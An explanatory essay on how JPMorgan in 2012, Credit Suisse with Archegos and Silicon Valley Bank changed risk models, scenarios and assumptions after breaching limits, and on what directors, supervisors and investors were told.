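The bank said in its January 2013 filing that it had improved its oversight of models. Its directors also accepted a recommendation that their risk committee receive more systematic reports on model approvals and on the response to significant breaches. Two days before the filing, JPMorgan had agreed to separate consent orders with the Federal Reserve and the OCC over the losses, which required further corrections.

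On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a new version, which the Federal Reserve issued as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, such as JPMorgan. They want each bank to adapt its checks to its size and the risks of its models.

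The new guidance still covers validation, monitoring and independent challenge. But according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. Supervisors can therefore no longer object to a poorly tested model solely because the bank departed from the guidance.

Banks should generally validate a model before using it, but FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* notes an exception for urgent business needs, provided the bank has other controls in place. An office in breach of its VaR limit could claim such a need. A sensible reviewer would then insist on a temporary control, such as running the old model alongside the new one and applying the limit to the higher figure. In JPMorgan's case, this would have kept the breach visible.

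The agencies exclude "simple arithmetic calculations" from their definition of a model and give spreadsheets as an example. JPMorgan's VaR model ran in Excel but would almost certainly still count, because it used statistical theory to produce an estimate. Its well-known error, however, was in simple arithmetic, so a bank that validated the theory but left the spreadsheet formulas out of the review could miss the same mistake.

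The agencies also left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance, describing them as new and fast-changing. They said in April that they would soon ask for information on how banks use AI and manage model risk more generally.

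## JPMorgan in 2012: the other warnings and what directors were told

The new VaR model removed one warning about the Chief Investment Office's credit derivatives, but JPMorgan had others, because it also limited the office's sensitivity to credit markets, losses in stress tests and actual losses. Between January and April 2012 the office exceeded its limits, including the one on VaR, more than 330 times, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. That count probably includes each day of a continuing breach, since one breach had lasted 71 days by mid-April. Despite the breaches, the traders kept buying until 23 March, and nobody properly raised the danger with the board's risk committee.

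This is awkward for the simple view that a bank can protect itself from a misleading summary figure by calculating several others.

### The $6.3 billion estimate

The Comprehensive Risk Measure estimates how much a portfolio could lose in a year of severe market stress, at 99% confidence. It came in with the Basel 2.5 rules, covers tranches and the positions that hedge them, and helps determine how much capital a bank needs. JPMorgan's Quantitative Research group, which was not part of the office, calculated it for the credit portfolio:

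| Date of positions | Comprehensive Risk Measure |
|---|---|
| 4 January 2012 | $1.97 billion |
| 11 January | $2.34 billion |
| 18 January | $3.15 billion |
| 22 February | $6.3 billion |

Technical problems then held up new results for five weeks, so the office did not receive the last figure until 2 March.

These amounts are much larger than the $66 million VaR, which covers only one day and ordinary markets. Scaling that VaR to a year at 99% confidence, using the square root of time and the bell-curve multipliers, gives about $1.5 billion. The same scaling of the old model's $132 million gives about $2.9 billion, close to the January estimate of $3.15 billion. The comparison is rough, but it would have given anyone who made it a reason to doubt the new VaR model.

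Peter Weiland, the office's senior market risk officer, wrote that a $6 billion loss would be "very difficult for us to imagine". He told Javier Martin-Artajo, who managed the traders, that the numbers looked "like garbage", and later explained that he meant they were unreliable.

On 7 March C.S. Venkatakrishnan, head of the bank's model risk group, gave a simpler explanation. He said that the model had not changed, but the office had sold protection on another $33 billion of index contracts, and an extra $3 billion of risk was reasonable for a position of that size. Martin-Artajo disputed the $33 billion and argued that index contracts did not belong in the measure. Patrick Hagan, the mathematician who had built the new VaR model, thought it "madness" to hope that a model could be valid for one-in-a-thousand outcomes.

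Hagan had reason to doubt the level of the figure, because nobody can backtest an estimate of such rare losses. But that does not explain why the figure tripled in seven weeks under the same model.

Hagan then tried another way to lower the figure. The bank applied the Comprehensive Risk Measure to one group of trades and a different capital charge to the rest. He proposed assigning each trade to whichever group produced the lowest total charge, and described the division as "a matter of labeling". Colleagues telephoned to warn him against putting such ideas in e-mails. At the end of March the bank let him choose the initial division, provided that trades then stayed in their assigned groups. The measure could therefore fall without the bank reducing its positions.

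The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion, almost exactly the February estimate. The match is partly a coincidence, because the traders added $40 billion of positions in March. But the estimate shows that a $6 billion loss was easy enough to imagine. The measure may even have been too low, since a loss of that size should occur only about once in a hundred years. The warning also came early enough to be useful, because by the end of February the portfolio had reported losses of only $169 million and the traders had not yet added the March positions.

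### Limits on credit spreads

A credit spread is the annual premium for protection against default. The office had limits on a measure called CS01, the amount it would gain or lose if every spread rose by 0.01 percentage points. For positions that it revalued daily, the limit was $5 million. The office exceeded this limit on 6 January, ten days before the VaR breach, and by 9 February its CS01 was $18.7 million. On 17 April it was nearly $59 million, 1,074% over the limit.

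When Ina Drew, who ran the office, heard about the breaches in February, she replied that she had "no memory of this limit" and considered it outdated. It may well have been, since JPMorgan's policy required a review of limits at least once a year and the office had not done one between 2009 and 2011.

Weiland objected that CS01 assumes all spreads rise by the same amount. The spreads of risky companies usually move much further than those of safe ones. Suppose the office loses $20 million for each 0.01-point rise in the spreads of safe companies and gains $4 million for each 0.01-point rise in those of risky ones. CS01 shows a loss of $16 million. If risky spreads rise five times as far as safe ones, the office gains $20 million on them, which cancels the loss. If they rise only twice as far, the office loses $12 million.

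The objection was fair, but JPMorgan's investment bank already had a version of CS01 that adjusted for these differences. The office reported an adjusted figure to senior managers in April, so it could probably have produced one in January.

Weiland and his colleagues preferred a second measure, CSW10%, which estimates the loss if every spread rises by a tenth of its current level. A spread of 1% rises by 0.1 points and a spread of 5% by 0.5 points, which largely answers the objection to CS01. On 22 March the office exceeded its limit on this measure too. Drew considered it the overriding limit, and the next day she ordered the traders to stop trading. She did not order them to reduce the portfolio, and the breach lasted until the end of April.

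The office's calculation was also more favourable. On 30 March its model put the CSW10% loss at $145 million, while Venkatakrishnan's group estimated $245 million. He traced part of the gap to the office's use of whole indices, whereas his group modelled individual companies.

### Stress tests, stop-losses and a missing limit

JPMorgan ran stress tests every week. On 29 March the bank's Chief Investment Office exceeded its stress limit, and the scenario with the largest loss was a hypothetical oil crisis. The result appeared in a report on 6 April, two weeks after trading had stopped and the same day newspapers wrote about the London Whale.

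A stop-loss advisory is a threshold for actual losses, so it needs no forecast. The office had thresholds for losses over one, five and twenty days, each set at $70 million. But when staff added up five days of losses, they left out any day's loss that exceeded the one-day threshold, to avoid what one employee called a "double-penalty". If a portfolio lost $20 million, $20 million, $100 million, $15 million and $10 million on successive days, its actual loss would be $165 million, but JPMorgan's method would give a five-day total of $65 million, which is within the threshold. An examiner at the OCC, the bank's main supervisor, wrote that the method "makes no sense". Even with this method, the office's losses exceeded the five-day threshold on 26 March.

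The office had no concentration limits, which cap the size of a position in any one instrument, although JPMorgan's investment bank used them for the same contracts. John Hogan, the bank's chief risk officer, told the Subcommittee that such limits would have kept the office from building positions so large. They would also have been harder to dispute, because checking them requires only a count of the contracts.

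| Measure | First breach in 2012 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| CS01 | 6 January | Staff criticise the measure and propose replacing it |
| VaR | 16 January | The bank raises its firm-wide limit and adopts a new model |
| CSW10% | 22 March | Drew stops trading but keeps the positions |
| Five-day stop-loss | 26 March | No serious investigation |
| Stress tests | 29 March | The breach continues through April |

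### Why so many measures had so little effect

Most of these measures had a real weakness, and the office's staff discussed each weakness separately. They argued that the old VaR model was too cautious, that CS01 ignored the differences between companies and that the Comprehensive Risk Measure relied on extrapolation. The growth of the portfolio can explain why all the figures rose together, which such different faults cannot easily do.

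The people judging the objections also had little independence. In February a risk manager in London sent a draft explanation of the CS01 breaches to Iksil, whose strategy had caused them, and asked whether he agreed. Weiland told the Subcommittee that enforcing limits was not his job. The office had no chief risk officer of its own until Irvin Goldman took the post in January 2012.

A conflict of interest explains this only in part, because the OCC received regular reports of the breaches and did not ask about them either. In 2011 it had also failed to follow up on eight breaches of the stress limits. Dimon and other executives said a breach was meant to start a discussion rather than force a sale. But in the discussions that followed, staff talked mostly about raising limits or replacing measures, and very little about the trades.

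The CSW10% breach was a partial exception, because Drew acted on it within a day. She probably did so because her own staff had recommended the measure and she had no ready argument against it, but by then the portfolio was too large to sell without heavy losses.

### How the traders hid losses

While the risk measures were rising, the traders were understating the portfolio's losses. Dealers quote a range of prices for a credit derivative, from what they would pay to what they would charge. Accounting rules require firms to use the price within that range that best represents fair value, and most use the midpoint. The office also used the midpoint until late January, when it began choosing prices closer to the end of the range that reduced its reported losses.

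Suppose a bank has sold five years of protection on $10 billion of debt, and dealers quote annual premiums between 1.00% and 1.04%. A seller of protection loses money when premiums rise, so valuing the position at 1.00% instead of the 1.02% midpoint hides a loss of about $10 million. A reviewer who checks only that the price is within the quoted range will find nothing wrong.

For five days in March, Julien Grout, the junior trader who recorded the prices, kept a spreadsheet of how far they differed from midpoint prices. By 16 March, the portfolio's reported losses for the year were $161 million, but its losses at midpoint prices were $593 million. Iksil told Grout that day that the gap was "getting idiotic". On 10 April, the first trading day after the newspaper articles, the office reported a loss of $6 million, and 90 minutes later changed it to about $400 million.

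This mispricing was separate from the change of VaR model, but it weakened the stop-loss advisories. The advisories used no risk model, yet they could still fail because they depended on reported losses, which were based on data the traders supplied.

The office and JPMorgan's investment bank were assigning different values to identical contracts. Trading partners challenged the office's values before JPMorgan's management acted, in disputes that reached $690 million. Nevertheless, on 10 May JPMorgan's controller concluded that the office had followed industry practice, although midpoint prices would have added about $500 million to the first-quarter loss. JPMorgan changed its position only after investigators listened to recordings of the traders' calls in June. On 13 July it added $660 million to the first-quarter loss because it no longer believed that the traders had set their prices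 in good faith.

### What reached the chief executive and the directors

Dimon received several e-mails about the January VaR breach, some of which mentioned that an "improved" model would cut the office's VaR by 44%. He also received slides for a February business review that showed the fall and attributed it to a better method. Goldman remembered explaining the slide and getting no questions. Dimon said he did not recall the change and became aware of it only after "things blew up". Both accounts could be true, because a lower VaR looks like good news and a busy executive has little reason to ask about it.

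Hogan told the Subcommittee that the portfolio had not been on his radar in an "alarming way" before 6 April. But on 7 March Venkatakrishnan had e-mailed both Drew and Hogan, explaining the rise to $6.3 billion.

Directors received less information. When Drew described the office's investments to the board's Risk Policy Committee, she discussed a larger portfolio that contained the credit derivatives and did not mention them separately, according to internal documents. The committee met on 20 March, when the office had been over its CS01 limit for more than two months. In January 2013, a group of directors concluded in a review that managers had not raised the portfolio's dangers with the committee "as they should have", as quoted in the trade magazine Financial Advisor. Managers had already conceded much of this in JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), which described the office's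 judgement, execution and "escalation" as poor.

The Audit Committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, was also poorly informed. In late April 2012 senior managers ordered reviews of the office's controls and learned that the group that checked the traders' prices was "woefully ineffective" and too close to the traders, according to an SEC order quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *JPMorgan to Pay $920 Million Penalty for London Whale Losses* (2013). The managers did not tell the committee enough before JPMorgan filed its quarterly report on 10 May. In that report the bank called its disclosure controls effective, a conclusion it withdrew in August, according to SEC Actions' *This Week in Securities Litigation (Week ending September 20, 2013)* (2013). An SEC enforcement statement reproduced by the magazine CFO described the committee as "in the dark" while managers decided how much to disclose.

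It is less clear whether the directors share the blame. The board's own review found that the facts did not imply its practices had fallen below the required standard (Fortune, 2013). Harvey Pitt, a former SEC chairman, told the magazine he was sceptical, because hiring outside lawyers does not remove bias if the bank's employees direct the work. In November 2012, the OCC wrote that the Chief Investment Office had faced "little effective challenge from either the board or executive management", and that risk reports had not shown how quickly positions were changing.

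The directors' defence is reasonable for the weeks in which managers withheld information. It is weaker for the years before, when the board could have asked for a separate report on credit derivatives or on every serious breach. JPMorgan's experience is evidence that extra measures did not restrain managers, but it leaves open whether directors would have used them better, because the measures did not reach the directors in any useful form.

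### What investors were told

On 13 April 2012 JPMorgan published its first-quarter results and gave the office's average VaR as $67 million, close to the previous quarter's figure. It did not disclose that it had calculated this figure with a new model. The omission mattered more because the bank had answered early questions about the London Whale by referring analysts to the VaR figures in its annual report. An analyst who compared those figures with the new one would have concluded that the office's risk had hardly changed.

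The same day, Dimon dismissed the press coverage as a "complete tempest in a teapot". Two days earlier he had received a presentation showing the size of the positions. Douglas Braunstein, the chief financial officer, said the positions were "fully transparent to the regulators", although the bank had only just described them to the OCC in general terms.

On 10 May JPMorgan returned to the old model and revised the average VaR to $129 million. In its written report the bank mentioned only a method "consistent with" the one used in 2011, but Dimon told analysts on a call that the bank had replaced its VaR model and now considered the replacement inadequate. Analysts immediately asked when the model had changed and how long the bank had tested it. Dimon later told the Subcommittee that VaR was a "deceptive" measure, but he accepted that a figure of $150 million might have led investors to ask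 questions.

Executives said they had expected the portfolio to recover. Some also feared that other traders would exploit any details of the positions. This was a legitimate reason to keep the positions confidential, but the bank could have disclosed the change of model without revealing any trades.

The Subcommittee itself mistakenly described $67 million as the most the office could lose in a day. Losses should exceed a one-day 95% VaR on about one trading day in 20. The Subcommittee's criticism of the filing still holds, but its mistake shows how easily even careful readers take VaR for a maximum.

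### Penalties and remedies

In September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million in penalties to settle with several regulators (SEC, 2013). The SEC's share was $200 million, and the bank admitted wrongdoing (Canellos, 2013, *Statement on SEC Enforcement Action Against JPMorgan*). Another $200 million went to the Federal Reserve, partly because the bank had not properly told its directors about weaknesses that managers had found (Federal Reserve, 2013, *JPMorgan Chase & Co. to pay $200 million for oversight, management, and controls deficiencies*). The board had already halved Dimon's pay for 2012, to $11.5 million.

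American authorities charged Martin-Artajo and Grout with fraud in August 2013, while Iksil cooperated with prosecutors. In 2017 prosecutors dropped the criminal charges, saying they could no longer rely on Iksil's testimony. The SEC then dropped its civil case, so no American court decided whether the two men had committed fraud.

The directors' review recommended systematic reports on model approvals and serious breaches, and clearer presentations on the main risks of each business. JPMorgan Chase told investors that the review also recommended giving the Risk Policy Committee a say in hiring or dismissing the chief risk officer. These changes would give directors more information from a chief risk officer who depends less on the other executives.

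Management set 260 limits for the office, including 29 for the credit portfolio. Staff must now report any breach that is more than 30% over the limit, or lasts three days, to the chief executive and other senior managers. The Subcommittee doubted that this would help, since Dimon had known about the January breach and the office had ignored most of its limits when it had far fewer. It preferred a rule requiring managers to investigate the cause of a breach and cut the position within a few days, without raising the limit.

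The Subcommittee also urged regulators to treat any new model that sharply lowers measured risk with "extreme skepticism", and to demand proof that the lower figure is accurate. This rule would probably have delayed the office's VaR model, but it would not have covered the stop-loss arithmetic or Hagan's relabelling of trades, because neither required a new model.

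## Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank: measures changed after limits were breached

Managers at Credit Suisse in 2020 and Silicon Valley Bank in 2022 responded to a breached limit by changing how the bank calculated the risk figure, as managers at JPMorgan had in 2012. Credit Suisse measured what it could lose if a client defaulted, and Silicon Valley Bank measured how a rise in interest rates would affect the value of the whole bank, so neither figure was a trading desk's VaR. Both cases came after the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis.

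Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when the American investment firm Archegos Capital Management defaulted in March 2021. The fullest account is Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for a committee of the bank's directors after more than 80 interviews.

### How Credit Suisse lent to Archegos

Archegos invested the personal fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, and held many of its positions through total return swaps. In such a swap, the bank pays the client any rise in a share's price, and the client pays the bank any fall, plus interest. The bank usually buys the shares itself, so its gains and losses on them offset the swap payments. If the client stops paying, the bank must sell the shares and bear any further fall in their price.

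The client deposits initial margin to cover this risk. If a client defaults on swaps covering $100 million of shares, and the price falls 30% before the bank can sell, the bank loses $10 million with a 20% margin and $22.5 million with a 7.5% margin.

In 2019 Credit Suisse cut Archegos's margin on swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%, after Archegos said that another bank offered better terms. The cut was easier to justify then because Archegos mainly used its swaps to bet on falling prices, which partly offset the shares it held in a separate account at the bank. During 2020 Archegos began using the swaps to bet on rising prices, but the margin stayed low. The margin was also fixed in dollars, so if a $100 million position doubled in value, the original $7.5 million would cover only 3.75% of it. By September 2020, Archegos's average margin on swaps was 5.9%.

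### Potential exposure and scenario exposure

Credit Suisse used two measures to limit its risk from Archegos. One was potential exposure, an estimate, at 95% confidence, of the most the bank could lose if a client defaulted. To calculate it, the bank took the VaR of the client's portfolio and subtracted the money it expected to hold from the client at default. For example, if the VaR is $120 million and the bank holds $100 million, the potential exposure is $20 million.

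Potential exposure therefore leaves out the largest losses, as VaR does, and is also unstable. If the VaR in this example rises by 10%, to $132 million, potential exposure rises by 60%, to $32 million. If the client deposits another $20 million instead, potential exposure falls to zero, however large the portfolio is.

Scenario exposure is the loss in a stress test minus the client's margin. The test Credit Suisse normally used was the "Severe Equity Crash", in which shares fall by 30% in developed markets and by 45% in Japan and emerging markets. Every share in a market falls by the same percentage, so a client can lower its scenario exposure by betting against a share index. For example, a client might own $5 billion of shares in a few American media companies and bet $5 billion against an American index. The client would lose nothing in the scenario, but would lose $2 billion if the media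 shares fell 40% while the index stayed level.

When Archegos exceeded its scenario limit, Credit Suisse encouraged it to add bets against stock indices. The bets reduced the reported exposure but gave little protection if shares collapsed in the few companies that made up most of the portfolio.

### The switch to a milder scenario

By 10 April 2020, Archegos's potential exposure was $203 million, about ten times its limit of $20 million. Staff did not trust the figure because Credit Suisse had changed the calculation in January and data errors had produced some very high results for other clients. Staff relied more on scenario exposure, but Archegos soon exceeded its $250 million limit on that measure too, with $604 million in mid-July and $847 million on 12 August.

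In late August the bank's independent credit risk department insisted that Archegos deposit more margin before adding to its largest positions. The head of the separate risk unit within the business that dealt with Archegos proposed a less severe test, the "Bad Week" scenario, in which shares fall by 20% in developed markets and 30% elsewhere. He argued that Archegos owned shares in large companies that the bank could sell quickly, and that Credit Suisse could end the swaps on any day. The credit risk department agreed.

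A slightly milder scenario can reduce the exposure a great deal, because the bank subtracts the same margin from a smaller loss. If a client has net holdings of $5 billion and margin of $600 million, a 30% fall in prices gives an exposure of $900 million and a 20% fall gives $400 million. Reducing the assumed fall by one-third therefore reduces the exposure by 56%. Archegos's reported exposure dropped from almost three and a half times the limit in late August to almost twice the limit on 1 September.

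After the switch, Archegos still exceeded its limit almost every week until it defaulted, but the excess looked much less serious. In early February 2021, its exposure was about $595 million in the Bad Week scenario and about $1.4 billion in the severe one.

The argument for the milder scenario had some merit in September 2020. More than half of the portfolio, by value, was in positions smaller than half a day's trading in the shares. But four positions already equalled two to four days of all trading, too much to sell quickly. By January 2021 Archegos estimated that it would need two weeks to a month to sell everything. Credit Suisse kept using the Bad Week scenario until late February.

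The bank's contractual right to demand more margin at three days' notice was also less useful than it appeared, because the business regarded using it as a "nuclear" option that might end the relationship.

### Higher limits and a figure near zero

Credit Suisse also raised its limits, as Lehman had. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's bank supervisor, staff in the United States negotiated and oversaw the swaps but recorded them in British subsidiaries. One subsidiary had a limit of $400 million on exposure to a client with Archegos's credit rating, under another severe scenario. In October 2020 a senior risk officer approved a temporary increase to $900 million. The credit risk department had asked for it partly because a sudden demand for margin might cause "irreversible damage to the client relationship". In December the bank moved the swaps to a subsidiary with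 a limit of $800 million, which Archegos also exceeded immediately.

In the annual credit review of January 2021, the credit risk department lowered Archegos's internal rating from BB- to B+ because of its volatile results, concentrated portfolio and heavier borrowing. But it also recommended raising the fund's potential exposure limit from $20 million to $50 million, when the bank's guidance for a fund rated B+ was $10 million. Archegos's potential exposure was about $46 million at the time, so the new limit ended the breach, but only for a few days.

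| Date | Potential exposure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2020 | $203 million | $20 million |
| 24 August 2020 | $528 million | $20 million |
| End of December 2020 | $31 million | $20 million |
| 12 February 2021 | $517 million | $50 million |
| 28 February 2021 | $0.5 million | $50 million |
| 5 March 2021 | $0.2 million | $50 million |
| 12 March 2021 | $227 million | $50 million |

Three weeks before Archegos defaulted on 26 March, its potential exposure was close to zero, so an executive who looked only at that figure would have seen no cause for concern. The figure had fallen in February, partly because Archegos had deposited $500 million of extra margin. Credit Suisse's lawyers also suspected that the model treated shares of Chinese companies listed in New York as if they moved like American indices.

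The staff's distrust of the measure was therefore partly justified, but it doesn't excuse their response to the earlier breaches. In mid-February the new model gave $529 million and the model the bank had retired a year earlier gave $195 million, both far over Archegos's limit.

### The margin that Credit Suisse did not collect

In February 2021 the credit risk department wanted Archegos to deposit another $1 billion. The head of the business's risk unit replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and the two sides eventually accepted $500 million.

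Credit Suisse already had a system that adjusted margin automatically as a client's portfolio changed. Staff calculated that Archegos would have to post another $3 billion if the existing rules for its other account were applied to its swaps. The lawyers found no evidence that the business passed this figure to the credit risk department. The head of the risk unit instead asked for a more lenient set of rules, which would have required about $1.3 billion. Archegos ignored the proposal. On 8 March a committee of senior managers decided to ask for $250 million if the talks made no progress.

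Between 11 and 19 March, Credit Suisse paid Archegos $2.4 billion in swap gains that Archegos was entitled to withdraw. Shares in ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest holding, began to fall on 22 March. Two days later, Archegos told the bank it could not pay the next margin call. An extra $3 billion of margin could have covered more than half of the eventual loss, if Archegos had agreed to provide it. After the default, Credit Suisse moved 195 clients to the automatic system in 90 days, so the technology was not a serious obstacle.

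### What Credit Suisse's committees and directors heard

In March 2020 Credit Suisse lost $214 million on the default of another hedge fund, Malachite. Its internal auditors concluded that potential exposure was not designed to capture extreme market moves and that the standard scenarios were too generic for hedge funds. The board demanded an investigation and received regular updates on the remedies. One remedy was the Counterparty Oversight Committee, the group of senior managers that later discussed the $250 million request.

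The committee had good information about Archegos. For its first meeting, on 29 September 2020, members received a page that listed the client's potential exposure as $395 million and its scenario exposure as $921 million. The page also mentioned Archegos's heavy borrowing, volatile results and large positions in single companies. The committee agreed to return to Archegos at a future meeting but set no deadline for ending the breaches, and it did not discuss the client again until 8 March 2021.

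At that meeting, members heard that Archegos had swap positions of $20 billion, compared with $5 billion for the next-largest client. The lawyers found no evidence that any member told the board or the group's top executives. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer could not recall hearing of Archegos before the evening of 24 March.

Outside the committee, the two co-heads of the business received weekly reports that included Archegos, but neither thought he was responsible for its swaps. The bank's risk committees used data that were four to six weeks old. A new breach was also easy to ignore because so many were already open. In October 2020 internal auditors counted 1,004 open breaches of clients' limits, most of which had come from market movements and had lasted 100 days on average.

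Directors may have had another source of information. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, a trade-press article, noted that American rules for swap dealers require a board or chief executive to review quarterly reports on risk exposures. The chief executive of the British subsidiaries was also the group's finance chief. It is not known who handled those reports, so it is unclear whether the warning stopped where the lawyers thought it did.

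The lawyers blamed management more than measurement, and wrote that the risks "were identified and were conspicuous". They were broadly right, because although the milder scenario and the higher limits helped managers put off a difficult conversation with a client, the remaining breaches were large enough to justify having it. The bank dismissed nine people and cancelled or recovered $70 million of bonuses, according to Fortune (2021).

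### Silicon Valley Bank and economic value of equity

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology and life sciences companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its clients raised money and deposited it. It had about $212 billion of assets when it failed on 10 March 2023. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, so uninsured depositors had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they doubted the bank.

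The Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal supervisor, published a review of the failure in April 2023. One chapter, *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, describes how SVB had put much of its money into long-dated mortgage securities. These carried little risk of default but lost value when interest rates rose. SVB planned to hold about $91 billion of securities to maturity, and these had an average duration of 6.2 years. Multiplying duration by the change in rates gives the approximate loss, so a rise of one percentage point would reduce their value by about 6.2%, or $5.6 billion.

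Economic value of equity is the present value of a bank's assets minus the present value of its liabilities. To measure interest-rate risk, the bank estimates how much this difference would change if rates moved by a set amount. The result depends heavily on the bank's estimate of the duration of its deposits. Most of SVB's customers could withdraw their money at any time, but a deposit that stays for years at a low rate is cheap funding, which becomes more valuable to the bank when market rates rise. This gain appears in the calculation as a fall in the present value of the deposits.

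Suppose a bank has assets of 100 with a duration of four years, deposits of 90 and equity of 10. If rates rise by two percentage points, the assets lose 8. The effect on equity depends on the assumption about deposits:

| Assumed duration of deposits | Fall in value of assets | Fall in value of deposits | Loss of equity value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 8.0 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 years | 8.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
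| None | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 |

If deposits are assumed to stay for two years, the bank loses 44% of its equity value. If they are assumed to stay for four years, it loses 8%, and if all the depositors leave at once, it loses 80%. The bank owns the same assets in each case, so a manager can reduce the reported risk by assuming that customers will stay longer.

### The deposit assumption of April 2022

SVB had exceeded its limits on this measure on and off since 2017, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review. In January 2022 managers told supervisors they were considering a longer assumed duration for deposits, and in April they adopted it, citing a consultant's study and the bank's own analysis. The reported risk fell, although SVB had sold no securities and added no protection.

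The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* called the change poorly supported. Most of the deposits had arrived recently, so there was little history for judging how long they would stay. Rising rates also tend to shorten the duration of deposits, because customers move their money to accounts that pay more. Many of SVB's clients were young companies that also needed to spend their deposits to stay in business.

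Meanwhile, SVB began selling its hedges against rising interest rates in March 2022 and had removed them all by July, partly to take profits and partly because managers were more worried about falling rates. The new assumption about deposit duration was supposed to offset the longer duration of the investments. But customers moved into accounts that paid interest, the duration of the deposits fell, and SVB was over its limits again later that year.

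The change probably did not cause the failure by itself. SVB had been in breach for most of the period since September 2020 without correcting the mismatch, so a continuing breach in 2022 might not have led it to act either. Acting was also harder by then, because accounting rules let SVB carry the securities it planned to hold to maturity at their original cost, but selling some of them would generally have required it to recognise the losses on all of them. The best time to respond would have been 2020 or 2021, while SVB was still investing the new deposits. But the lower figure did remove an argument against selling the hedges while rates were rising quickly.

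### A second change, to the liquidity test

SVB also changed its liquidity stress test, which estimates whether a bank has enough cash, or assets it can quickly turn into cash, to survive a wave of withdrawals. Supervisors had criticised the old test in November 2021, and SVB introduced a tougher one in 2022, which it failed repeatedly. At the end of August, the 30-day shortfall was about $18 billion.

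In October managers revised their assumptions about undrawn loans and payments during the day, which lowered SVB's estimated cash needs over 30 days by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish why they had made the revisions but found the timing concerning. It objected to SVB restoring compliance by changing assumptions instead of raising cash. SVB also took some real steps, such as borrowing more from a Federal Home Loan Bank, a government-sponsored lender to American banks.

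Supervisors were more concerned that the test had always assumed a large part of the withdrawals in a crisis would come after the first 30 days. Including those withdrawals in the first month could have added as much as $27 billion to the projected outflow. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after.

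### What SVB's directors and investors saw

SVB's board set its overall tolerance for interest-rate risk using net interest income, the difference between what a bank earns on its assets and what it pays for its funding. The measure covered only the next 12 months and a gradual fall in rates of one percentage point, so it gave directors no information about the risk from rising rates, which eventually damaged the bank. Managers expected higher rates to raise income, because SVB's loans would earn more while most deposits still paid nothing.

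Silicon Valley Bank's managers reported the breaches of limits on economic value of equity to the board's risk committee, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew about them. Managers did not properly explain the liquidity problems to the board until November 2022. By then they also expected net interest income to fall, although their model had predicted a rise.

According to Bloomberg Law's *SVB’s 10-K omitted voluntary risk metric it had used for a decade*, SVB had published economic value of equity for a decade but left it out of its last annual report, on 24 February 2023, without explaining why. The disclosure was voluntary, and the accounts still gave the unrealised losses on securities, so a careful reader could have found the problem another way.

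The Federal Reserve concluded that SVB's directors and managers had failed to manage its risks, and that its own supervisors had been slow to understand the problems and to make the bank fix them. It also blamed the lighter rules it had adopted in 2019 for banks of SVB's size. An internal report for the last quarter of 2021 noted the breach on economic value of equity, and another in June 2022 listed SVB among the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to capital, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. Despite these warnings, supervisors rated SVB's handling of market risk as satisfactory until the bank failed, though they had decided to downgrade it. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2023) agreed that supervision had not kept pace with the bank's growth and complexity.

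### How the changes compare with a new VaR model

At both banks, as on JPMorgan's trading desk, the people who changed the measure had an interest in a lower figure. The head of the risk unit at Credit Suisse had previously worked in sales, where Archegos was one of his clients. SVB's managers had no trading positions to protect, but until the end of 2022 their pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns, and not on any measure of risk.

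Independent risk staff offered little resistance. At Credit Suisse, the credit analyst responsible for Archegos wrote in early September 2020 that a salesperson still learning the job was running the business's risk unit. The analyst's department had accepted that unit's milder scenario only days earlier. SVB's financial risk group tended to work with the business instead of challenging it.

JPMorgan's VaR model contained an error that a reviewer could find by checking the formula. Credit Suisse and SVB changed assumptions, so their arithmetic could be correct. These changes were also harder to test against results, because a bank cannot backtest a stress scenario, and an assumption about how long deposits will stay can take years to check. SVB did not backtest its interest-rate models. Credit Suisse's Bad Week scenario was easier to defend when the bank adopted it than SVB's change, because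 much of Archegos's portfolio was easy to sell. SVB lengthened its estimate of how long deposits would stay just as rising rates were giving customers a reason to move them.

Simpler figures that did not depend on these assumptions showed the danger at both banks. Securities made up 55% of SVB's assets, more than twice the average for large American banks outside the very biggest, and more than 90% of its deposits were uninsured. At Credit Suisse, the committee's papers in September 2020 put the year's revenue from Archegos at $9.7 million, about 1% of what the bank could lose in its worst scenario.

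## Evidence across many banks

UBS, Lehman Brothers, JPMorgan, Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank became famous because they lost so much money. Other banks used similar figures and did better, so these cases cannot show how often a summary figure misleads people. Studies of banks' daily records and comparisons between firms are more useful for that, although they provide much more evidence on the accuracy of VaR than on its effect on directors.

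### Eleven firms in 2007

In late 2007, seven supervisory agencies from five countries compared 11 of the world's largest banks and securities firms. They sent each firm a long questionnaire, met its senior managers in November, and drew on what they already knew from supervising the firms. They published their conclusions in March 2008 in the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence*.

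VaR was a key measure at most of the firms, whether or not they suffered large losses, and most said it had performed as expected. The firms that avoided large unexpected losses tended to combine it with other measures, such as gross and net notional amounts, stress tests and detailed daily profits and losses. They could also change the assumptions in their models quickly. The firms that did worse depended on one or a few methods and seldom questioned the results.

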